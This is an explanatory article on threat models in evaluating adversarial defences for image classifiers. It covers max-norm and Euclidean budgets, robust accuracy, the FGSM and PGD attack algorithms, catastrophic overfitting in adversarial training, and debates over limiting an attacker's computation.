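# Threat models in the evaluation of adversarial defences: max-norm bounds, attack algorithms, and white-box and black-box access

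## What does it mean to say that a defence is robust?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, often by a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers have studied the problem most closely in image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list, and have proposed many defences. A defence that works is usually called "robust", but the word has a definite meaning only under a stated threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, what they may change and what they know.

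### Classifiers, adversarial examples and defences

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a grey-scale image of h by w pixels as a vector of h × w brightness values between 0 and 1, and a colour image as a vector with three such values per pixel. The colour photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers. The classifier is a function that turns this list into one probability per class and returns the class with the highest probability. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are internal numbers set during training.

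Training relies on a loss function, which measures how wrong the model is on a given input. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 yields a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 yields about 2.30. Training calculates how the loss changes with the model's parameters and adjusts them to reduce it. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and calculate how the loss changes with the pixel values. The result is the input gradient, a vector with one entry per pixel value. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase or decrease in that value would raise the loss, and its size shows how quickly.

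Very small changes to an image can change a classifier's answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that GoogLeNet classified correctly and shifted every input value by 0.007, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. That shift equals the smallest step in an 8-bit image file, once converted to the network's input scale. GoogLeNet then misclassified the photograph, although it looked the same.

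A defence is any measure meant to stop adversarial examples from fooling a model. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) sorts defences into rough, overlapping families. Some train the model on adversarial examples or otherwise make it less sensitive to small changes, some clean up the input before classification, and some add randomness or combine several models. Certified defences come with a proof that they hold for a stated range of changes to the input.

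### Measuring the size of a change

The literature mostly uses three measures of how small a change is. An image with only four pixel values might, for example, be changed by (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0).

- The max norm, also written L-infinity, is the largest change to any single value: here 0.04.
- The Euclidean norm, or L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes: √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.
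- The zero norm, or L0, is the number of values that change at all: here 2. (Mathematicians would not call it a norm, since doubling the change leaves the count as it was. For colour images Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a pixel with three altered colour values counts once.)

The measures can rank the same changes differently. A shift of 0.03 in all four values has a smaller max norm than the previous change (0.03), but a larger Euclidean norm (0.06) and a larger zero norm (4).

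Max-norm and Euclidean limits used for real images permit considerably different changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, which allows a max-norm change of 8/255 in one CIFAR-10 ranking and a Euclidean change of 0.5 in another. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, 8/255 lets every value move by eight levels. An attacker who moves all 3,072 values that far produces a Euclidean change of about 1.74, more than three times the second ranking's limit. An attacker in the second ranking may instead move one value by 0.5, about sixteen times the first ranking's limit. Neither set of permitted changes contains the other, so a good result in one ranking does not by itself imply a good result in the other.

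### The three parts of a threat model

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence and divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The attacker's goal determines what counts as a success. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong label, so it needs C(x′) ≠ y, where C(x′) is the label the classifier gives to the altered image x′ and y is the true label. A targeted attacker wants a particular wrong label t, so it needs C(x′) = t. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so a model that withstands all untargeted attacks within some limit also withstands all targeted attacks within it. But a model that withstands attacks aimed at one label may still fail against untargeted attacks. For example, it might never mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign and still mistake it for something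 else. Some applications have a one-sided goal. The maker of a malware detector may care a great deal about malicious programs that pass as harmless and very little about harmless programs that are flagged as malicious.

How an attack's success rate is calculated depends on the attacker's goal. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues divide by the number of images the model classified correctly before the attack, but for targeted attacks they divide by the total number of test images. Papers also differ on whether an altered image must receive a wrong label or only a different label from the one the model gave the original.

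Capabilities are what the attacker may do to the input. Usually, the altered image must lie within a distance ε of the original, under some stated measure, and ε is called the budget. The perturbation set contains all the changes this rule permits. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) points out that some limit is necessary, because an attacker without one could swap in a different picture. The limit need not be a distance. For example, a malware author can rewrite as much of a program as he likes, provided it still does its damage.

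The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where they have the model's parameters and understand the defence, to black-box access, where they lack the parameters and have to work from queries or other models.

Some papers use "threat model" to mean only one of these three parts. Jordan and colleagues define it as a function from an image to the set of its permitted alterations. Croce and colleagues likewise identify it with the perturbation set, having fixed white-box access for the whole benchmark. This usage is harmless within a paper that holds the other two parts constant, but it causes problems when readers compare results from different papers. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that attack success rates are not directly comparable across threat models or objectives.

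### Why a claim needs a threat model

No classifier is robust to every possible change to its input, so the unqualified claim that a classifier is robust is false if taken literally. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a max-norm budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle, since no pixel value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 from the middle. The classifier must give that rectangle some label. With ten equally common classes, the label is wrong for nine tenths of the images that could have produced the rectangle, so no defence can exceed 10% accuracy at that budget.

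If "this defence is robust" means only that the defence withstands small changes made by reasonable attackers, no experiment can contradict it. Whatever counterexample a critic finds, the defender can answer that the change was too large or that no real attacker would know so much. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues argue that even research with no security purpose needs a threat model.

A precise robustness claim might state that at least 70% of the CIFAR-10 test images keep their correct label under every max-norm change of up to 8/255, against an untargeted attacker who knows the parameters. A critic can refute it by producing permitted changes that make the model misclassify more than 30% of the images. The critic must also keep to the limits stated in the claim. If a defence is claimed to be robust to Euclidean changes of up to 1.5, a successful attack measured in the max norm refutes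 the claim only if its changes also stay within 1.5 in the Euclidean norm, though it may otherwise still be a valuable finding about the defence's usefulness.

A threat model can be precise but unrealistic. The attacker it describes is hypothetical, as the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) notes, and may not resemble anyone who would attack the system.

### Three reasons for testing, and the threat models that suit them

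How much realism matters depends on why anyone is running the test. Carlini and colleagues distinguish three common motives.

The first is security, where somebody stands to gain if the system fails. Here the threat model should describe a plausible attacker, which depends mostly on the application. For a spam filter on a company's own servers, the attacker probably cannot read the parameters, wants spam to pass as legitimate mail, and can rewrite the message freely as long as it still sells the product. A tight limit on the size of the change would be hard to justify. Carlini and colleagues also question a common example, the altered road sign that misleads a self-driving car, because real attackers may have little financial reason to alter signs.

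The second motive is to learn how a system behaves in the worst conditions it might meet, even if nobody is attacking it. Random testing is poor at finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. A deliberate search can do much better, and the "attacker" is then only a name for that search. It makes sense to give this attacker complete knowledge of the system, since the aim is to find failures by any available means. The choice of perturbation set needs more justification, because the set should cover the variation that the environment can actually produce. If an exhaustive search of the set finds no failures, none will occur within it by chance, but a failure that took a careful search to construct may be so rare in ordinary use that it hardly matters.

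The third motive is to compare classifiers with people. Carlini and colleagues observed in 2019 that on tasks where classifiers outscored humans, an adversary could often reduce the classifier to random guessing with changes that would not trouble even an uninformed person. They took this to suggest that classifiers and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways, though they noted that people who see an image only briefly appear to be vulnerable to some adversarial examples. For this comparison, the perturbation set should contain changes that don't affect human judgement, and no single budget does that for every kind of image. People can often still read the handwritten digits of MNIST, another standard test set, under max-norm noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

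### Robust accuracy and minimum distance

Once the threat model is fixed, robustness can become a number. The most common one is robust accuracy. For N test images xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, a classifier C, an untargeted goal and a perturbation set Δ, it is

robust accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ min over δ in Δ of 1[C(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong, and xᵢ + δ must be a valid image, with all values between 0 and 1. Because the minimum is inside the sum, the attacker may choose a different δ for each image, and a single δ that causes an error is enough to make that image count as wrong. The formula then averages the results over the test set. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the same structure but averages the largest loss within the perturbation set instead of scoring each image as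 right or wrong. Because Δ includes δ = 0, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the model gets right.

The gap between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack is still wide. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys RobustBench entries and reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model at a max-norm budget of 8/255 classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under the leaderboard's standard attacks. On a test set of 10,000 images, the attacks make the model misclassify roughly 1,800 that it would otherwise get right.

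The other measure has no fixed budget and instead uses the smallest change to each image that produces an error. Researchers report the mean or the median of these minimum distances. Robust accuracy at budget ε can be computed from the same distances, because it is the share of images whose minimum distance is greater than ε. An example with two invented models and five images shows how these summaries can lead to different conclusions. Distances are in units of 1/255, and a distance of 0 marks an image that the model gets wrong without any attack.

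| | Minimum distances | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 12/255 | Mean distance | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0, 2, 6, 10, 20 | 40% | 20% | 7.6 | 6 |
| Model B | 0, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 80% | 0% | 7.2 | 9 |

Model B looks twice as good as model A at 8/255 but useless at 12/255, while the mean distance slightly favours model A. Rankings of real defences also depend on the budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) varied the budget and found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the Euclidean ranking. The paper argues for reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget, which contains the information in both the accuracy at a single budget and the mean distance.

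### Why the exact value is usually out of reach

Both definitions require a search through every permitted change, and there are too many to check. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move by up to eight brightness levels in either direction, each value has 17 possible settings, and the image has about 10 to the power 3,780 variants (somewhat fewer if some values are near black or white). Random sampling does not help much, because it can estimate an average but can easily miss a worst case that occurs in only a tiny fraction of the variants.

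Cleverer methods face a theoretical limit. Most modern classifiers contain ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit that can switch between these two states within the perturbation set doubles the number of combinations a proof may have to consider. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying the robustness of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) showed that, for one way of measuring distance, it is also hard to approximate the minimum distance to an adversarial example within a guaranteed factor.

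Robustness can sometimes be computed exactly, even though the problem is hard in general. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encoded the on-or-off states of the ReLUs as whole-number variables and used an optimisation solver to determine whether each test image had an adversarial example within the budget. For one MNIST classifier at a max-norm budget of 0.1, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest, so its robust accuracy is exactly 95.62%. The same method can find the minimum distance to an adversarial example by repeating the test at different budgets to narrow down where the result changes.

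Verification programs have since improved a good deal, but the problems they are tested on are still small compared with the leaderboard's. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition of an annual contest. One task used networks of a few million parameters on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, and set 100 images per network with 100 seconds for each. Another used two small vision transformers, with two and three layers, at a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. The contest also included a network of 138 million parameters, though some of the questions about it concerned changes to a single pixel.

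For most defences, then, researchers can only establish lower and upper bounds on the true robust accuracy. A certificate proves that no permitted change fools the model on a given image, so the share of images with certificates is a lower bound. Croce and colleagues report that this bound is often far below the true value, especially for models not trained for certification. The share of images that survive an attack is an upper bound, because a better search might defeat some of them. Papers usually report this upper bound as the measured robust accuracy. Likewise, the distance at which an attack succeeds is an upper bound on the true minimum distance. RobustBench therefore lists the result of its standard attacks alongside the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. For the top CIFAR-10 entry in the 2021 rankings, these figures were 66.58% and 66.56% respectively, but the true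 value is still unknown despite this close agreement between attacks.

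## How do FGSM and PGD work, and why is neither a threat model?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) are widely used methods of searching for adversarial examples. Both follow the input gradient to look for a harmful change within a given budget. Neither describes an attacker, although people sometimes treat PGD as if it did when they call a defence "robust to PGD". A defence that survives PGD may still have adversarial examples within the budget.

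### FGSM: a single step

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM in 2014 and used it to make the altered GoogLeNet photograph. The attacker wants to raise the loss L as far as possible without moving any pixel value by more than ε. Close to the original image x, the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the change δ:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here g₁ to gₙ are the entries of the input gradient at x. Each product involves only one pixel value, and the max norm limits each value separately, so the attacker can maximise the products one at a time. The best choice is δᵢ = +ε where gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. Together these choices give the FGSM formula:

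x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries. If a pixel value ends up below 0 or above 1, the attacker sets it to the nearest valid value. The attack needs only one gradient calculation.

This formula holds only for the max norm. Under a Euclidean limit, the same reasoning gives a step along the gradient itself, which changes values with larger gradient entries more. Deriving the algorithm therefore requires choosing the perturbation set first.

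### A linear classifier, where FGSM is exact

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Suppose it has three inputs and assigns class A when the score w · x + b is positive and class B when it is negative, with

w = (0.5, −1, 2), b = −0.2, x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4)

The score is 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.7, so x gets class A, which we assume is the correct label. To lower the score, the attacker reduces the first and third values and raises the second. Moving each by ε lowers the score by 0.5ε + 1ε + 2ε = 3.5ε. No other permitted change lowers it further, because each value has already moved as far as allowed in the direction that lowers the score. The label flips once 3.5ε exceeds 0.7, or when ε exceeds 0.2. With ε = 0.25, for example, the altered input is (0.35, 0.45, 0.15) and its score is −0.175.

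FGSM finds exactly this change. The usual loss is a curved function of the score, so the straight-line formula gets the size of the increase wrong. At ε = 0.25, it predicts that the loss will rise from 0.40 to 0.69, but the loss actually rises to 0.78. The loss always rises when the score falls, though, so FGSM still picks the worst direction. Therefore, if FGSM fails against a linear classifier, no adversarial example exists within the budget.

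Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain why tiny changes can have large effects. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, the attacker can shift the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though the max norm of the change does not. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a budget of 8/255 allows a shift of about 96m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift the score by only 1.7m if the weights are all about equally large.

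Goodfellow and colleagues then applied FGSM to trained models with a budget of 0.25. A linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on the FGSM images. A neural network trained on all ten MNIST digits misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images. They took the success of such a simple attack as evidence that neural networks behave much like linear models, and argued that this is the main cause of adversarial examples.

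But the resemblance is only approximate. The gradient at x describes the loss only near x, and FGSM moves every value the full distance ε without checking whether the gradient still points the same way there. A failed FGSM attack therefore proves much less about a neural network than about a linear classifier.

### PGD: many small steps

PGD recalculates the gradient as it goes. In the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard in 2017, it works as follows.

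1. Pick a random starting point in the perturbation set, for instance by shifting each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current point, and move each value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the perturbation set. For the max norm, this means clipping each value so that it is within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1.
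4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. If wanted, restart from a new random point. The image counts as broken if any of the runs succeeds.

In symbols, one pass through steps 2 and 3 is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(gᵗ))

where gᵗ is the gradient at the current point xᵗ and Π is the projection. (The method has "descent" in its name because raising the loss is the same as descending on minus the loss.)

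With a budget of 8 levels, a pixel value with an original brightness of 100 may range from 92 to 108. If it is at 107 and the gradient entry is positive, a step of 2 takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. A pixel value that started at 3 may range only from 0 to 11, because brightness cannot be negative.

Mądry and colleagues used these settings for CIFAR-10, with seven steps during training and 20 in their hardest test. Each step moves a value by at most 2 levels, and the permitted range is 16 levels wide, so a run that starts at one end can reach the other in 20 steps but not in seven.

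FGSM is the special case of PGD with one step of size ε, starting from the original image. On a linear classifier, the sign of the gradient never changes, so PGD gives the same result as FGSM if it takes enough steps. The two can give different results on a neural network.

### A point where FGSM fails and PGD usually succeeds

Suppose an input consists of a single value, which the attacker may change by any δ between −0.3 and 0.3. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so the model makes an error when the margin is negative. In this invented case, the margin follows straight lines between four points:

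| Change δ | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −0.5 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.9 |

The model errs for every δ from −0.3 to about −0.235, so adversarial examples fill roughly 11% of the permitted range.

FGSM misses them because the margin at δ = 0 falls gently towards the right, so the method jumps to +0.3, where the margin is still 0.9 and the label is still correct. PGD without a random start also fails, however many steps it takes, because it moves right in small steps and stops at the same place.

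With a random start, a run that begins to the right of the peak at −0.1 moves towards +0.3 at every step, and one that begins to the left moves towards −0.3, where the model errs. The left part is 0.2 wide and the whole range is 0.6 wide, so each run has a one in three chance of success. Ten independent runs all fail with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%.

That figure holds only if each run is long enough. With steps of 0.01, a run that starts just left of the peak needs 14 steps to reach the adversarial examples. If every run stops after five steps, only those that start left of about −0.185 succeed.

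| Search | Chance of finding no adversarial example |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% |
| PGD from δ = 0, any number of steps | 100% |
| Ten random guesses | 32% |
| PGD, ten random starts, 5 steps of 0.01 | 12% |
| PGD, ten random starts, 20 steps of 0.01 | 1.7% |

The point is non-robust at a budget of 0.3 in every row of the table. It would be robust at a budget of 0.2, because the model correctly classifies every input within that distance. Switching to another algorithm changes only the chance of detecting the non-robustness.

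A common check, recommended by Carlini and colleagues, is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack succeeds more often. They note that passing this test is not conclusive, and in this example PGD from δ = 0 passes it but misses every adversarial example. They also recommend trying random starting points, and ten of those would almost certainly expose the error.

### The threat model sets the limits and the algorithm searches within them

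Jordan and colleagues define an attack as a function that takes an image and returns one image from the set that the threat model allows. Their experiments list the threat model and the search procedure separately. One threat model limits changes in pixel values to 8 levels, another limits rotations to 7.5 degrees, and a third limits shifts of the picture to 3.2 pixels. They list PGD as a search procedure for all three, and also list FGSM for the first. Saying that an attack uses PGD therefore doesn't specify how the attacker may change the image.

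Mądry's group ran a contest, the *MNIST challenge* (2017), whose threat model named no attack algorithm. The organisers trained a network and invited anyone to attack it by submitting a file of altered versions of the 10,000 MNIST test images. Any altered image was acceptable if every pixel stayed between 0 and 1 and within 0.3 of its original value. The organisers counted how many images the network still classified correctly. They encouraged entrants to disclose their methods but did not require it.

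The organisers later released the network's parameters and kept a list of attacks that used them. FGSM left the network with 96.36% accuracy. PGD with 100 steps lowered it to 92.52%, or to 89.62% with 50 random restarts. The strongest attack on the list, from August 2021, lowered it to 88.00%. The network and the threat model were the same for every attack, so the network's true robust accuracy was at most 88.00%, and an evaluation with FGSM alone would have overstated it by more than eight percentage points.

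Each of these figures is an upper bound, because an attack tests only one altered version of each image, A(xᵢ), instead of all the permitted ones:

(1/N) Σᵢ 1[C(A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ] ≥ robust accuracy

A failed search therefore doesn't rule out an adversarial change to the image within the limits, but a successful one proves that such a change exists. Anyone can verify this by checking that the change is within the limits and running the model once, regardless of how the attacker found it.

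In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the model's true worst-case loss and the loss that the attack achieves. They argue that even when researchers cannot calculate this gap, they can often reason about it in advance by asking whether their evaluation would find adversarial examples if any existed. FGSM clearly would not find them in the one-dimensional example.

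Running several attacks tightens the bound, as long as the results are combined image by image. If one attack breaks images 1 and 2 and another breaks images 2 and 3, the model has failed on three images, although each attack breaks only two.

### What stronger searches found on the same network

The experiments that established PGD as a standard attack showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to withstand max-norm changes of up to 8/255, then attacked it with full access to its parameters.

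| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 30 steps, Carlini and Wagner's loss | 46.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

On a test set of 10,000 images, 20-step PGD fooled the model on about 1,000 more images than FGSM did. The 30-step attack fooled it on slightly fewer images than the 20-step attack because it maximised a different loss function, so the number of steps alone does not determine an attack's strength. Zheng et al., in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, later reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model from the same laboratory to 44.71% at the same perturbation budget.

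These historical results are far below those of today's best models, but measured accuracy still varies with the attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a more recent CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD had an accuracy of 48.35% under 10-step PGD, 46.31% under 50-step PGD and 44.33% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks.

### What happens when a network trains against FGSM

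The gap between an attack algorithm and a threat model can grow much larger when a network is trained to resist that algorithm. In adversarial training, the trainer attacks the network at every step and adjusts its parameters so that it classifies the altered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues describe the aim as minimising the worst loss within the perturbation set, which training approximates with an attack algorithm. The network therefore learns to resist the perturbations that the algorithm finds, which may be only a small part of the set.

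Goodfellow and colleagues reported the first results with FGSM. They trained an MNIST network on a mixture of clean and FGSM images, and its error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with two kinds of random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. However, the main attack in these tests was FGSM, the same attack used in training.

Mądry and colleagues later tested FGSM-trained networks against PGD and found no robustness at large budgets. They attribute this to FGSM producing a very restricted set of altered images, which a network can learn to handle without becoming robust to others. At small budgets, the loss is often close to linear across the perturbation set, so FGSM finds nearly the same images as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train against.

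Researchers call the sudden form of this failure catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM at a budget of 8/255. In one pass through the training data, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, though the network still withstood FGSM. Pan then repeated the training, saving the parameters every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. FGSM and PGD changed the images in similar directions before the collapse but in unrelated directions afterwards, so training no longer exposed the network to the changes that would fool it.

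A weak version of PGD did not reveal the problem either. Pan found that accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while 10-step PGD was defeating the network. Three such steps can move a value at most 6/255 from its starting point, less than the budget. An evaluation with that attack would have shown a large improvement in robustness.

Researchers are still studying why the collapse happens. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that some of the FGSM images made during training have a lower loss than the clean images, although the FGSM step is meant to raise it. A few of these images appear before the collapse, and a training method that discourages them can prevent it. Pan instead examined the parameters and found that moving from a robust set to a collapsed one changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but destroyed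 about 70% to 77% of the robustness to PGD. Minimising the FGSM loss alone therefore does almost nothing to move the parameters back towards the robust set.

The collapse can be avoided. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compared FGSM and PGD on Caltech256, a set of photographs. A network trained from scratch with FGSM at a budget of 8 had almost no robustness to PGD. When the researchers instead adjusted a small part of an already trained network, FGSM remained stable up to a budget of 12 but fell far behind PGD at 16. According to *SORA* (2026), Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that starting FGSM from a random point can also prevent the collapse.

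Researchers keep trying to repair single-step training because training with PGD is slow. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) calls PGD the de facto standard for adversarial training, but in the comparison in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, it took about 3.5 times as long as training with FGSM. Pan's remedy improves the single-step method and regularly checks the network with 10-step PGD. When accuracy under PGD drops, the program resets the parameters to their recent average. Networks trained this way kept 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. So a weak attack can help train a robust network, provided a stronger one tests the result.

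### Can a limit on computation belong to a threat model?

Steps and restarts take computing time, which is limited for every real attacker. A defender could argue that the threat model should include this limit, and that "an attacker who can run 20 steps of PGD" roughly states it. On that view, the name of an algorithm would be part of the threat model.

Mądry and colleagues made a more careful proposal of this kind, which was to consider all "first-order" attackers, meaning those who use only the gradients of the loss with respect to the input. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five test images. The runs ended at many different places, often far apart, but the final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would find a much higher loss than PGD. If so, a network that withstands PGD would withstand every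 first-order attacker. They compared this to cryptography, where security guarantees usually cover only attackers whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that it makes no sense to limit an attacker's computation artificially, for example to fewer than several thousand steps. In their view, a defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Carlini wrote in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) that no reasonable threat model lets an attacker calculate 10 or 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. A year later, he and eight co-authors, including Mądry and Goodfellow, softened this to "few reasonable threat models".

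Mądry could agree with both positions because they concern different things. A limit of 100 steps applies to one algorithm, and an attacker can get around it by running more steps or using a better method. The first-order proposal covers every gradient-based method, with any number of steps. It is a conjecture about how well PGD searches compared with other such methods.

It has held up fairly well as such a conjecture on the network from the *MNIST challenge*, where accuracy was 89.62% under PGD with 50 restarts and almost four years of further attacks lowered it by only 1.62 points. But it works less well as a description of what attackers can do, because they don't have to use gradients. A defence can make its gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples, which is known as gradient masking. The defence would then be robust to first-order attackers by definition, but an attacker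 could still work out how to change an input by comparing the model's outputs at nearby inputs. Uesato and colleagues used a method of this kind to defeat several defences that had resisted gradient-based attacks.

Judgements about which attacks are computationally feasible have also proved unreliable. Xie and colleagues proposed a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image before classification. They measured 32.8% accuracy against an attack that considered a small number of these random choices, and dismissed an attack over many more as computationally impossible. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner optimised the altered image against random samples of the choices, which reduced accuracy to 0% at a max-norm bound of 0.031.

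Limits on an attacker's computation can still be legitimate if there is good reason to think that no algorithm gets around them. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a classification task where this is the case. In the simplest version, every input comes with a short digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the classifier rejects any input whose signature does not match. An attacker who alters the input must also forge a new signature, which standard cryptographic assumptions imply is infeasible in polynomial time. An attacker with unlimited time could try every possible signature until one fits, so adversarial examples exist for this classifier even though realistic attackers cannot find them.

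A learner normally sees only examples and has no separate key for checking signatures, so the full construction puts a checking key in each input, encoded so that an attacker would have to change a large part of the input to replace it. Garg and colleagues also describe a task in which the classifier must give every input one of two labels and may not reject any. Attackers with limited computing power almost never succeed on this task, but those with unlimited computing power can make the classifier wrong about half the time. Garg and colleagues built these tasks for the proof and left open whether anything similar is possible for practical problems such as image classification, where an ordinary photograph carries no signature to check.

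Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) also build computing limits into their definitions, in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* They measure resources by circuit size, which is roughly the number of elementary operations a circuit performs. A defence must withstand every attacker up to a given size, whatever method the attacker uses, either by answering correctly or by flagging the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from natural ones. For classification tasks that can be learned with sufficiently small circuits, they prove that there is an attack that fools every much smaller defender, a defence that withstands every much smaller attacker, or both. "Much smaller" means below roughly the square root of the other side's size, so a defender with a trillion operations would be protected only against attackers with fewer than about a million, a limit that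 attackers could exceed by renting more computers.

A threat model can also limit the attacker's computing power for practical reasons. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) studies how attackers could make AI agents better at hacking, assuming a fixed amount of computing power. They may use it to modify the model, change the software around it or make repeated attempts. This limit describes a resource that a real attacker might lack, and it lets the attacker choose the method. "Twenty steps of PGD" is not a limit of this kind, because an attacker who can run 20 steps can usually run 1,000, and can use the same computing time for a different attack.

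## What does a max-norm bound idealise?

The limited precision of image files originally motivated the max-norm bound. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that digital images often store each value in 8 bits and so discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. If every change to an image is too small for the sensor or the file to record, a classifier should not change its answer. This argument leads directly to the max norm because a sensor rounds each value separately, so the number of changed values and the total change don't matter as long as no single change is large enough to register.

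On this reasoning the budget should be about 1/255, but researchers usually test with larger ones. (ImageNet, in the table below, is a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes.)

| | Budget | Brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of an 8-bit file | 1/255 | 1 |
| Usual budget on ImageNet | 4/255 | 4 |
| Usual budget on CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8 |
| Usual budget on MNIST | 0.3 | 76.5 |

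These are conventions that change over time. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) used 16/255 on ImageNet because other leading defences did so at the time.

### From sensor precision to unchanged labels

An image file does record a change of eight levels, so sensor precision cannot explain why a classifier should ignore it. The larger budgets assume instead that changes of this size do not alter the true label. Goodfellow and colleagues already relied on this assumption when they used a budget of 0.25 on MNIST. They reasoned that each MNIST pixel roughly records "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should cope with values anywhere in a range 0.5 wide, and they observed that people read such images without difficulty. Carlini and colleagues state more generally that small changes should not alter the classifier's answer because they do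 not alter the true class.

If the true label matters, the perturbation set should contain every change that wouldn't alter a human observer's answer. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, call this the ideal but add that nobody can define it rigorously, so researchers use simple norm limits instead.

In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) write that the choice of budget is often arbitrary and that papers typically justify it by inspecting some altered images. In their experiments, they aim for the budget that reduces a model's accuracy to a third of its clean value. This makes different norms comparable, but it doesn't show whether the altered images keep their true labels.

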